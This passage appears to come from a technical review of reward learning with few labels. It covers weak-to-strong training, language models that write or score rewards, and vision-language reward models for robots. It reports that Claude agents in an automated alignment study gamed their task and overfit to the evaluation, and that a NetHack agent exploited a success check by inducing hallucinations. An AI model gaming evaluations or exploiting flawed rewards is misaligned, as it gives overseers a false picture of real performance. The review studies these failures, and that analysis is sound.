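The helpfulness formula, with natural logarithms, would put the larger model's advantage at about 1.5 points for the Llama pair and 1.1 for the Qwen pair. The actual advantage ranged from almost nothing to more than five points, depending on the family and the dataset. Parameter count is evidently a poor predictor of how much a larger model helps with a given set of labels.

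The small gaps also make PGR erratic. With Qwen on Anthropic Helpful, a gain of 0.45 points over the supervisor is a PGR of 173%. Ordinary weak-to-strong training on the Qwen family gave PGRs from −89% to about 1,000%. Gains in points are the safer measure, and they were often modest.

Transfer to other datasets was the larger problem. Ordinary students fell an average of 6.4 points short of the ceiling on datasets they hadn't trained on. About 1.2 of those points came from the weak labels. The other 5.2 remained when the strong model trained on true labels from the original dataset, so neither a bigger encoder nor a better supervisor would have closed most of the gap.

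Le and colleagues tried to protect the pretrained features by penalizing the squared distance between the student's last-layer vectors and those of a frozen copy of the original model. With Llama trained on HelpSteer3, this raised the student's gain over its supervisor from 1.7 to 3.6 points on HelpSteer3 and from 1.5 to 8.2 points on Anthropic Helpful. Keeping the weights close to their starting values gave gains of 2.7 and 4.2 points. The feature penalty didn't always help, and Qwen trained on HelpSteer3 stayed 2.6 points below its supervisor on Anthropic Helpful. The weakest of the three penalties worked best, so the tuning may have missed the best setting. Le and colleagues don't claim that drifting features are the only cause of failed transfer.

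Much higher recovery is possible on a single benchmark. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two researchers spent seven days tuning known methods on a chat preference dataset, with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student, and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude reached 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic also reports that the agents gamed the task in ways its researchers did not anticipate, and it considers overfitting to the evaluation a central difficulty. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains vanished in production. Computing PGR requires true labels, and each copy of Claude had access to an evaluation server, so a method tuned against that score has used more than the weak supervisor's labels.

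## Language models that write or score rewards from a few examples

Weak-to-strong training changes the strong model's weights, but a developer can also keep a pretrained language model's weights fixed and put a task description and a few labeled episodes in its prompt. Anything the model gets right beyond what those labels determine must come from its earlier training or the wording of the prompt. Researchers have used language models to produce rewards in three ways.

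| Method | What the language model produces | What people supply | What scores behavior during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted scoring | a verdict on one episode | a description or a few labeled episodes | the language model |
| Reward code | a program | a task description, plus a success measure or comments on videos | the program |
| Distilled comparisons | a choice between two items | a prompt describing what to prefer | a small network trained on the choices |

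Distilling comparisons does train a network, but its labels come from the language model, and people write only the prompt.

### Asking for a verdict

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, built each prompt from a description of the task, the user's objective, a text record of the episode, and a question asking whether the episode met the objective. A short program converted GPT-3's answer into a reward, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and the researchers trained an agent on these rewards. They also wrote a true reward for each objective and used it to check GPT-3's labels and the trained agents.

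They tested this on three tasks. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. The agent had to respond as a particular user would, for example by rejecting any offer below 30%. In the matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose an action and a table gives their payoffs. GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes that met a standard such as equality. In the negotiation task, an agent divided books, hats and balls with a partner and had to negotiate in the style the user wanted, such as stubbornly or competitively.

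The table shows the percentage of correct labels and the percentage of correct behavior by the trained agents. In the matrix games, the baseline is GPT-3 without the objective in its prompt. In the other two tasks, it is a small network trained on the same labeled examples.

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Labels, baseline | Labels, GPT-3 | Agent, baseline | Agent, GPT-3 reward | Agent, true reward |
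|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | 10, or 1 with an explanation | 67 | 91 | 67 | 90 | 100 |
| Matrix games | none | 19 | 61 | 54 | 88 | 100 |
| Negotiation | 3 with explanations | 50 | 90 | 33 | 80 | 84 |

In the negotiation task, the small network fitted its three training examples perfectly but labeled new negotiations with about chance accuracy. It needed hundreds more labels to match GPT-3, which supports the claim that pretraining can replace labels.

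Each example in GPT-3's prompt, however, came with a short written explanation, which the network couldn't read. In the Ultimatum Game, the network and GPT-3 did about equally well with 10 labeled offers and no explanations. With one labeled offer and an explanation, only GPT-3 stayed accurate. Removing the explanation lowered its accuracy by about 32 points. Much of the saving in labels therefore came from the human-written explanation.

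The size of the pretrained model mattered too. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights and GPT-3 has 175 billion. GPT-2 labeled about three in four negotiations correctly, which was 15 percentage points below GPT-3 and 24 above the small network, whose labels were about as accurate as guessing. Yet agents trained on GPT-2's labels did slightly worse than agents trained on the network's labels.

Ten people also tried the method with styles of their own choosing. Each picked three example negotiations, labeled them and explained the labels. They rated the resulting agent 3.72 out of 5 for matching their style, and rated an agent trained with the labels reversed 1.56. Reversing the labels reversed the agent's behavior, so GPT-3 was using them.

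### Four labels in a prompt and in an untrained network

Suppose a user wants a stubborn negotiator and labels only four negotiations. The prompt describes the game and gives the four negotiations as text, each followed by the question "Was Alice stubborn?" and the user's answer. A fifth negotiation and the same question come last. In the fifth, Alice asks for the book and all three balls five times in a row, Bob refuses each time, and they end without a deal. A capable language model should answer "Yes", which becomes a reward of 1.

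A network with random weights could get the same four labels, with each negotiation reduced to four facts.

| Negotiation | Alice repeated an offer | They reached a deal | Alice got more points than Bob | Alice made more than three offers | Stubborn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no | No |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | Yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | yes | No |
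| 5 | yes | no | no | yes | ? |

Both players score zero without a deal, so only 12 combinations of these facts are possible. There are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ ways to mark each combination as stubborn or not. Only 256 of these fit the four labels, and half of those mark the fifth negotiation as stubborn, so counting the rules that fit gives the network no basis for either answer.

"Alice repeated an offer" and "Alice got more points" both fit all four labels but give different labels for the fifth negotiation, so a preference for simple rules doesn't determine which one is right either. A linear classifier that starts from zero weights would give the two facts equal weight, because their columns are identical in the training data.

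The language model can settle the question because the prompt contains the word "stubborn", which in ordinary English describes someone who keeps repeating a demand. The four labels mostly confirm this meaning. If the prompt used a meaningless word instead, the model would face much the same ambiguity as the network. Four yes-or-no labels carry at most four bits of information, and the model's pretrained knowledge of the word supplies the rest.

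### Writing the reward as code

A language model can also write the reward function itself. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) used GPT-4 in a search loop to write reward functions for simulated robots.

1. Give GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define its variables, without any existing reward function.
2. Ask for 16 reward functions, each a program that also reports the value of its separate components.
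3. Train a policy on each one.
4. Score each policy with a fitness function, which is the task's true measure of success.
5. Put the best reward function back into the prompt, with its components' values and the fitness score at several points in training, and ask for 16 improved versions.

The researchers ran five rounds and repeated the whole search five times, so one task could take up to 400 reward functions, each with its own training run.

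One reward function for turning an object in a robot hand shows why the feedback helps. The first draft added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, so the reward increased as the fingertips moved away. A revision replaced this term with $e^{-10x}$, where $x$ is the distance, so that the reward is highest at contact. It also added a penalty on spinning speed and adjusted the weights.

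Eureka's rewards outperformed rewards written by experts on 83% of 29 tasks, although the training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards. Removing the reward components' values from the feedback lowered the average score on the nine tasks from one of the two benchmarks by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 drafts beat 32 first drafts, so the gain didn't come only from having more drafts to choose from.

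Eureka saves the work of designing a reward, but it doesn't reduce the labels needed for reward prediction, because it relies on a fitness function that scores every candidate policy. For the 20 two-handed tasks, this function was a success signal from the simulator, which is the same information a reward predictor would have to learn from human labels.

Ma and colleagues also tested the loop without a fitness function. A person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change. Most of 20 outside users preferred the resulting gait to the one from the automatic search, even though the preferred gait was slower.

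*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is built around this kind of feedback. GPT-4 received a goal in words, a compact description of the robot and objects, and sometimes a reward program for a similar task. It wrote a reward program and corrected it until the code ran. After each training run, a person watched videos of the policy and wrote a comment, and GPT-4 revised the program. Before any human comments, the programs did about as well as or better than expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks.

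The comments helped when the goal was ambiguous or the first program failed. For example, a four-legged robot told to lie down could lie on its back or its front, and a one-sentence comment specified which the user meant. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example program, but the improvement was smaller when it had started without one. Comments therefore helped most when the draft was already close to a working reward. The researchers wrote the comments themselves, without looking at the code, so the results may overstate what ordinary users would achieve.

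A reward program also resembles a frozen encoder with a small head, because its components act as features and only its few weights and constants are left to fit. Theory for linear rewards predicts that fitting so few parameters takes few comparisons, provided that the program includes the right components. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an extension of Eureka in which a language model writes the reward functions and the method then fits their numeric parameters to preferences with the Bradley–Terry loss. Those preferences come from critic programs that a language model also wrote, so this design doesn't test how many human labels would be enough.

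### Later searches for reward code

Much of the work since 2025 tries to remove the fitness function or reduce the number of training runs. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) replaces the fitness function with a vision-language model that compares the trained policies after each round. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the language model write its own performance measures from a description of the task. Neither method needs a person to define success in numbers, but any error in how the model assesses success affects which reward is selected.

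Other methods change the search. *R^2E* (2026) assigns different roles to parallel calls of the language model, on the grounds that Eureka treats the model as a plain random sampler. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) skips evaluations it expects to be redundant and reports better rewards with less computation than earlier methods. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) trains the reward-writing model on the validation performance of the policies its rewards produce. In mathematics, its rewards improved on a plain reward for correct answers, but adding the same building blocks directly made results worse.

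Comparisons between these methods are hard to trust if each uses a different language model or number of trials. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) tests its own method and five earlier ones with the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, and the same limit of 72 reward functions for locomotion tasks and 128 for the other three groups of tasks. Even a study that aims for sample efficiency allows dozens of reward functions per task. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids testing so many reward functions by having a coding model rewrite the robot's controller after each trial, without reinforcement learning. In exchange, its peak performance is lower on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

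### Comparisons distilled into a small network

Calling a large language model to score every step of a long training run takes a lot of computation. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, avoided this in NetHack, a dungeon game whose levels change with every play. The game shows a short text message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers collected games from an agent at different stages of training and sampled pairs of screens. They asked Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion weights, which message in each pair was better, and allowed it to choose neither.

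They then trained a small network to give each message a score, using the Bradley–Terry loss. For a pair where the model chose neither, the loss was

$$-\tfrac12\big[\log P(A\succ B)+\log P(B\succ A)\big],$$

which is smallest when the two scores are equal. The reward used in training was the network's score divided by a power of the number of times the message had already appeared in that game, and scores below a threshold counted as zero. The division stops an agent from collecting reward by opening the same door over and over.

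An agent trained only on this reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Agents trained on both the learned reward and the game's own reward also made progress on tasks where agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded. On one of these tasks, success rates rose with the size of the Llama 2 model, from 7 to 13 to 70 billion weights.

The small network read messages one character at a time and had no pretraining. Everything it learned about NetHack came through the language model's labels, so the method needs few human labels but still needs many labels overall. Here the pretrained model provided the labels, whereas in the probes on frozen models it served as the encoder.

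A single sentence in the prompt replaced many human labels. Adding "Prefer agents that maximize their gold" produced an agent that collected 106% more gold, and a sentence favoring combat produced 150% more kills. A sentence favoring descent into the dungeon increased descents by only 17%.

Two later papers extend the method. *MaestroMotif* (2024) learns a separate reward for each skill. It uses the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which returned a usable preference for about 98% of pairs. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) gathers the language model's feedback while the agent trains, so it doesn't need a dataset collected beforehand.

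### Inferring a preference from comparisons in the context

A model can also infer what someone wants from a few comparisons, without any description of the goal. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do this for navigation and robot control. The pretraining data covered many tasks, each with comparisons showing which of two actions or two episodes was better. Given a few comparisons from a new task as input, the network chose actions consistent with them, without any change to its weights.

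The researchers report performance comparable to methods that had seen the true rewards. The network was not a language model, and it produced actions rather than reward scores. Its pretraining tasks came from the same distribution as the test tasks. The researchers describe the method as spreading a similar total number of comparisons over many tasks, so each new task needs few. This is the two-stage procedure from the theory of transfer between tasks, except that in-context learning replaces training a new head.

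General language models get no such task-specific pretraining, but in Kwon and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 inferred a user's approximate threshold from 10 labeled offers without being told the rule. A small network did equally well, because a threshold on one number is easy to learn from 10 labels.

### Labels chosen for their mutual consistency

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed human labels altogether. They searched for a set of labels $D$ that the pretrained model finds mutually predictable, by maximizing

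$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)-I(D).$$

Each term of the sum is the log-probability that the model assigns to label $y_i$ for item $x_i$ when the prompt contains all the other labeled items as examples. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose nine labels mark correct solutions as true and a tenth marks an incorrect solution as true. With the other nine in the prompt, the model might give the tenth label a probability of 0.1, which adds −2.3 to the sum. Changing the label to false might raise its probability to 0.9 and its contribution to −0.1. The search makes many such changes, starting from a few random labels. Without the contradiction count, the search could give every item the same label, because those labels would also be very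 predictable.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had found. They report that this matched training on accurate labels and beat training on crowdworkers' labels at checking mathematics solutions, judging truthfulness and comparing chatbot answers. They also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and both the reward model and the assistant outperformed versions trained with human labels.

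Consistent labels can still be wrong. A rule such as "the longer answer is better" would also give labels that predict one another well. The method works when the distinction people care about is also the one most natural for the model. When the researchers instead tested an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance.

### Whether the examples teach anything new

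A general doubt about learning from a few examples is that they may only select a notion the model already has. The poem result and several others suggest this. In the matrix games, naming the standard raised GPT-3's labeling accuracy from 19% to 61% without any examples. Motif worked well even with a prompt that gave no hints about what good play looks like. In the negotiation task, changing the explanations lowered accuracy more than changing the examples did.

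Labels still matter for choosing between notions, as the reversed labels in the study with ten users show. They can also specify something that has no common name, such as a cutoff of 30%, but there the language model needed about as many labels as the small network did. A language model therefore saves the most labels on goals that people often write about. A personal or unusual standard will probably require more examples or a written rule.

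### Sensitivity to wording and order

Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the "stubborn" style and measured how often GPT-3's labels were right.

| Prompt | Labeling accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 97 |
| "Stubborn" replaced by synonyms, including the rare "froward" | 91 |
| Different example negotiations | 93 |
| Different explanations, or none | 79 |
| Small network trained on the same examples | 58 |

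They conclude that the method is fairly robust, since every variant beat the network. That is reasonable for labeling accuracy, but they tested only one style and didn't train agents on the altered labels. They also didn't vary the order of the examples on its own, although they cite earlier findings that language models give too much weight to the end of a long prompt.

The Motif experiments suggest that a small change in labels can greatly change an agent's behavior after reinforcement learning. Klissarov and colleagues reworded their labeling prompt while keeping its meaning. Agents trained with the two versions performed about the same at maximizing the game score, but behaved completely differently when the task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. With the reworded prompt, the agent learned to go down and look for the Oracle. With the original prompt, it stayed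 on the first level, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. It then waited beside another monster until that monster appeared to be the Oracle, which the game's success check counted as finding the Oracle.

The researchers present this as a risk of combining rewards. An agent trained only on the game's reward never found the trick, and one trained only on the learned reward played sensibly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts their suggestion that the learned reward made the agent explore more and so exposed it to rarer parts of the game. Motif still did well on a version of the task that didn't count success while hallucinating, but its success rate was lower. Testing a prompt only by the accuracy of its labels would not have revealed the difference between the two versions.

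### Tasks the model has seen before

A language model may do well on a published benchmark because its training text included the benchmark or discussions of it. Kwon and colleagues tested this by shuffling which payoffs belonged to which actions in the matrix games. This keeps each problem equally hard but breaks its link to the textbook version. The advantage of naming the objective fell from 48 points to 36, so most of it remained. The researchers suspect that GPT-3 had seen the standard games in training, which would have inflated the original result.

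Ma and colleagues reply to the same worry about Eureka that both of their benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the benchmarks' own reward code. GPT-4 could still have drawn on older material, because tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart were common long before. Two other results are stronger evidence against copying. Eureka's rewards mostly correlated weakly with the expert rewards they outperformed, and Eureka also produced a working reward for spinning a pen in a simulated hand, a task the researchers added themselves.

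The same defense is weaker for Text2Reward, which used the same GPT-4 version. One of its two manipulation benchmarks, Meta-World, dates from 2020, so GPT-4 may have seen its expert rewards during training. The researchers removed each task's own expert code from the examples they gave GPT-4, but they could not remove any copies from its training data.

Motif is designed to use what a language model already knows about an environment. The researchers chose Llama 2 after checking that it knew enough about NetHack. The results show that a model can turn what people have written about a game into a reward, but they give no reason to expect similar performance in an environment nobody has written about.

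### Errors that averaging doesn't remove

Reinforcement learning averages over many episodes, so it can tolerate a judge that makes random mistakes. Suppose a judge approves every success and 5% of failures. If the mistakes are random, a policy that always fails gets an average reward of 0.05, a policy that always succeeds gets 1, and training still favors success. Suppose instead that the 5% consists of all the failures in which the agent announces that it has finished. A policy that always makes this announcement gets a reward of 1 without ever succeeding. Both judges have the same accuracy on the original episodes, but averaging over more episodes doesn't remove the second judge's mistake.

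A language model's mistakes are likely to be of the second kind, because the same model judges every episode with the same prompt. Kwon and colleagues also ran GPT-3 at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness from its answers, so asking again about the same episode would not have helped. Some of these mistakes may arise in the written answer rather than in the model's representations, since probes in the rubric study by Xie and colleagues were more accurate than the same models' written verdicts.

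In the negotiation task, the small network was about as accurate as GPT-3 at judging the "versatile" style, but only because it answered "No" 96% of the time and most negotiations weren't versatile. Agents trained on its rewards did much worse than those trained on GPT-3's, since a judge that almost always answers "No" gives an agent little to learn from.

Klissarov and colleagues let their model decline to choose, and they set scores below a threshold to zero, which they say reduces noise from an imperfect annotator. These steps help with uncertain judgments, but a confident, repeated mistake would pass through both. Training a small network on the answers doesn't correct such a mistake either, because the network learns to reproduce it. Using several models as judges would help only to the extent that their errors differ. People could check for repeated errors more directly by labeling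 a sample of the trained policy's episodes, where such errors would be most common.

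## Image and video encoders as reward functions for robots

Kwon et al. and Klissarov et al. gave their language models episodes that already existed as text. A robot's attempt at a task is recorded as camera images, so an encoder first has to represent whether a drawer is open or a cube sits on a block. Developers pretrain these encoders on videos of people, captioned images or robot recordings. For a new task, the user supplies a video, a goal image, an instruction or a set of labeled attempts, which take very different amounts of effort to produce.

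### A classifier for pairs of videos

*Learning Generalizable Robotic Reward Functions from "In-The-Wild" Human Videos* (2021) introduced Domain-agnostic Video Discriminators (DVD), an early method that drew on outside video. DVD trains a video encoder and a classifier to judge whether two videos show the same task. The training set has far more videos of people than of robots, and many tasks appear only in the human videos. For a new task, the user supplies one video of it. The classifier compares this video with the robot's attempt, and the reward is the classifier's estimated probability that both show the same task.

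DVD learns from images alone, so it can use videos of people even though a person's movements don't correspond to robot commands. Its labels record which task a video shows. These labels are easier to collect than judgments of success, but they contain little information about attempts that look right and fail. For example, a video of a robot pushing a drawer nearly shut may well count as the same task as a video of a person closing one.

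### Distance to a goal image

An embedding-distance reward needs no classifier. An encoder $\phi$ turns the current camera image $o_t$ and a picture $g$ of the finished task into vectors, and the robot earns reward for bringing the two closer together:

$$S(o;g)=-\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|,\qquad r_t=S(o_{t+1};g)-S(o_t;g).$$

If the distance to the goal image goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 2, the rewards are 3, −1 and 6. They add up to 8, the total reduction in distance, so the robot can't collect extra reward by moving back and forth.

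This reward is closely related to a linear head. If the encoder scales every vector to length 1, then

$$-\|\phi(o)-\phi(g)\|^2 = 2\,\phi(g)^\top\phi(o)-2,$$

which is a weighted sum of the current image's features, with the goal image's features as the weights. One picture thus supplies all the weights that a linear head would otherwise learn from labels. The drawback is that a picture doesn't indicate which features matter. A photograph of an open drawer also shows the position of the arm and the lighting, and the distance counts those too. Labeled attempts would let a head learn to ignore them.

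When a reward is computed from distances between encoded images, its quality depends on how the encoder was pretrained. *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022) pretrained an encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of videos of people. It combined time-contrastive learning, which gives frames close in time similar vectors, with a loss that aligns videos with language and a penalty that keeps most features near zero. It then froze the encoder and used its output as the input to robot policies. On 12 simulated tasks, this raised success by over 20% compared with training from scratch and by over 10% compared with general image encoders such as CLIP. A real robot arm learned a range of tasks in a cluttered apartment from 20 demonstrations. Those demonstrations trained policies, so the result doesn't directly show how many labels a reward would need.

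*VIP* (2022) designed its pretraining for rewards. It also trained only on videos of people, but used an objective from reinforcement learning that makes the representation an estimate of how much progress toward a goal remains. The resulting encoder gives rewards for robot tasks it has never seen, with no reward labels. The paper also reports that the encoder let real robots learn from a handful of stored trajectories, which, as with R3M, are the policy's training data.

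### Instructions and single demonstrations

*LIV* (2023) represents images and sentences in the same vector space, so the goal can be either a picture or an instruction. If the reward is viewed as a linear head on the image representation, the vector for "open the drawer" is the head's weights. The researchers used the pretrained model without further training to score unseen videos of people and robots, and to plan actions for tasks given in words.

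*RoboCLIP* (2023) also relies on a frozen model, but it scores a whole attempt by its similarity to one demonstration video or to a text description. A single demonstration is very little data, and it shows the task without any example of failure. The reward can therefore separate good attempts from bad ones only by how closely they resemble the demonstration.

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) say in *TOPReward* that embedding rewards such as VIP and LIV require fine-tuning for each task and have a limited connection to language. They developed a competing method, but later experiments on optimizing against LIV give their criticism some support.

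### Fine-tuned success detectors

*Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model with 3 billion weights, to answer questions about whether an attempt shown in a video had achieved its task. The researchers trained the vision layers and the layers that pass visual information to the language part, and froze the language layers. They used separate sets of labeled videos of a simulated household, real robots and people.

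"Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors" compares Flamingo with specialized detectors trained for each domain. The researchers did not expect Flamingo to beat these detectors on familiar data, and looked instead for robustness to new instructions and visual changes. They were therefore testing whether pretraining improves generalization from a given set of labels, not whether it reduces the number of labels needed.

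### Reading the reward from token probabilities

Chen and colleagues use a frozen video-language model and train nothing. Their prompt shows the model a video, states that it shows a robot completing a named task, and asks whether the statement is true. The reward for the video up to time $t$ is

$$r_t=\log p(\text{"True"}\mid \text{video up to } t,\ \text{instruction}).$$

They compared this with an existing method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which the model writes a progress value for each frame. The table shows how well each method's scores followed the true order of frames in successful attempts (1 is perfect) and how well they separated successes from failures. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. Robometer-4B is a version of Robometer with a trained success head.

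| Method | Frame order, 33 public datasets | Frame order, 113 new tasks | ROC-AUC, success against failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.316 | 0.728 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.874 | 0.942 | 0.939 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.890 | 0.864 | 0.965 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.930 |

The same 8-billion-parameter model did far better when the researchers read its token probabilities than when they had it write numbers. The gap resembles the one Xie and colleagues found between text probes and written verdicts.

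The ROC-AUC figures come from 279 attempts, 150 successful and 129 failed, all on one family of low-cost arms. Pairing each success with each failure gives 19,350 pairs, of which the 32-billion-weight model misordered about 680 and Robometer-4B about 1,350. By a standard approximation, each figure has a sampling error between 0.01 and 0.02. The 8-billion-weight model's lead over Robometer is therefore too small to distinguish from sampling error, but the larger model's lead is probably real on this kind of data.

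The score behind these figures is more elaborate than the formula above. Chen and colleagues measured how much the gap between the log-probabilities of "True" and "False" grew from the first three sampled points of the video to the last three, then combined this growth with the gap between "Yes" and "No" for the whole video. They chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts, so labeled attempts helped to design the method, although it trains on no labels. Standard chat formatting can substantially lower the method's accuracy, which may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose interface requires that formatting, reached a frame-order score of only 0.430.

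Frame order is a weak test, because a reward that only tracked elapsed time would pass it perfectly. Chen and colleagues therefore paired successful videos with instructions from other tasks, and found that the reward does depend on the instruction. The average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of "True" from about 19% to 0.6%.

They also used the reward to weight human demonstrations while fine-tuning a robot policy, with 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks. Steps that raised the reward received more weight, up to a factor of two. In ten trials per task, the weighted policy scored 40.7 out of 60, with credit for partial success, compared with 28.7 for ordinary imitation. This use gives the policy little opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, because it still copies what people did and never searches for behavior with a high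 score.

### Reward models trained on robot attempts

Robometer and RoboReward take the opposite approach and fine-tune a vision-language model on large collections of robot data. Robometer learns to predict progress for each frame and to compare whole attempts, and its developers released the training data as RBM-1M. RoboReward learns from human success labels and progress scores, shortened clips, and videos paired with altered instructions. It rates an attempt from 1 to 5.

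Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, tested a model before and after such training to measure its effect. RoboJev starts from a vision-language model with 27 billion weights. Chen froze the vision encoder and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 32 on the language layers, the reverse of the choice made for Flamingo. The training set had 52,598 attempts, of which 28,170 came from RBM-1M sources and 10,216 had labels from other AI models. RoboJev takes ten frames as input, plus final views from any extra cameras, and outputs a probability of success. The table compares it with its starting model on identical inputs.

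| Test set | Attempts | ROC-AUC, before | ROC-AUC, after | Balanced accuracy, before | Balanced accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 arm, new recordings | 268 | 0.979 | 0.993 | 88.1 | 95.2 |
| Two withheld tasks within that set | 80 | 0.978 | 0.986 | 91.3 | 92.5 |
| Other laboratories and robots | 459 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 79.4 | 78.2 |

Training on more than 50,000 labeled attempts raised the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures) by seven points on a robot included in its training data. On withheld tasks, the gain was one attempt out of 80. On other robots, the starting model did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

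Even the seven-point accuracy gain may overstate how much the model learned. The starting model ranked 97.9% of success–failure pairs correctly, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on this robot, and the accuracy figures use a fixed cutoff of 0.5. A developer might get part of the gain by moving the cutoff, which takes far fewer labels than training an adapter. Chen didn't compare the two methods.

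The training also included a penalty that kept RoboJev's predictions close to the starting model's on some of the research data. Without the penalty, the model scored 0.847 on other robots, compared with 0.890 with it. This matches Kumar and colleagues' concern that fine-tuning damages a pretrained model's performance on unfamiliar data, though each version had only one training run.

Robometer-4B scored ROC-AUCs of 0.777 and 0.818 on RoboJev's two main test sets, well below its 0.930 on the attempts that Chen and colleagues used in the TOPReward comparison. A visual reward model's ROC-AUC thus depends heavily on which failures the test contains.

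### Probes on frozen robot policies

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot commands. It learns to imitate demonstrations, which doesn't require it to estimate success. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) tested whether the frozen features of these models contain information about success anyway.

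They collected 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated tasks, which gave 311,719 frames. Each frame of a failed attempt got the target 0. In a successful attempt of length $T$, the frame at time $t$ got

$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

so the last frame got 1 and a frame 100 steps earlier got 0.37. They fitted linear probes to these targets. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in the targets that a probe predicts, for the best layer or feature in each family.

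| Frozen features | Held-out attempts at known tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pi0.5, a robot policy | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| OpenVLA, a robot policy | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2, a general image encoder | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP, a general image-text encoder | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |

Most studies of reward probes lack an untrained control like the random projection. It reached more than 70% of Pi0.5's $R^2$ in both tests, so a large part of what the probes predict doesn't require pretraining. Pretrained features raise $R^2$ by 0.16 to 0.18. Most of this gain comes from general image encoders, and a smaller part comes from training on robot data. Every probe used the same dataset, so the study doesn't show how few labeled attempts would be enough.

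Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of frames from the same task at the same time step, which removes the advantage of recognizing an easy task or counting elapsed time. Pi0.5 probes ranked 92% of these pairs correctly, averaged over ten runs, while controls with shuffled labels stayed at 50%. This is good evidence that the probes respond to the state of the scene. The comparison doesn't measure how much pretraining contributed, because it had no random-projection probe.

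Two further results show limits to using the probes as rewards. On RobotWin, another benchmark, they had an $R^2$ of 0.83 to 0.87 on known tasks but −0.78 to −0.93 on unseen ones, which is worse than a constant guess. When the researchers changed the instruction but kept the image fixed, one probe scored the original instruction higher in only 53.7% of cases, and other probes slightly favored the new instruction. The probes seem to respond to how promising a scene looks and only weakly to the instruction.

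In a final experiment, the researchers used a probe to help choose a robot's actions. The robot policy proposed 16 short sequences of actions, a simulator ran each one, and a selector picked one. On a plate-pushing task, the success rate was 44.3% with the selector, 26.7% with the policy's default choice, and 33.7% with a random pick from the same 16. The selector's result reflects both the probe and the simulator's true reward, because the selector chose among sequences that completed the task in simulation if there were any, and otherwise added the simulator's reward to the probe's score.

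### Failures that differ by a millimeter

A gripper a millimeter out of place can ruin a grasp yet look almost the same as one placed correctly. In *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff*, Sudhakar, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on such cases by giving them two frames and asking which showed more progress. In some pairs, the frames came from the same successful attempt, a short time apart. Other pairs matched a frame from a success with one from a failure that began in the same position.

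Averaged over eight simulated kitchen tasks, Gemini 3 was right 54.7% of the time, barely better than chance. ROVER, which breaks a video into subtasks and prompts a model about each one, reached 72.1%. Earlier methods averaged 73% when the frames were more than seven seconds apart and 56% when the gap was about one to five seconds.

This is compatible with the high scores that Chen and colleagues got from a frozen model, because they judged complete attempts, where a failure usually leaves the object in the wrong place. Sudhakar and colleagues tested distinctions that matter while the robot is still moving. They also used the models' written answers, and the TOPReward results suggest that token probabilities might have done better.

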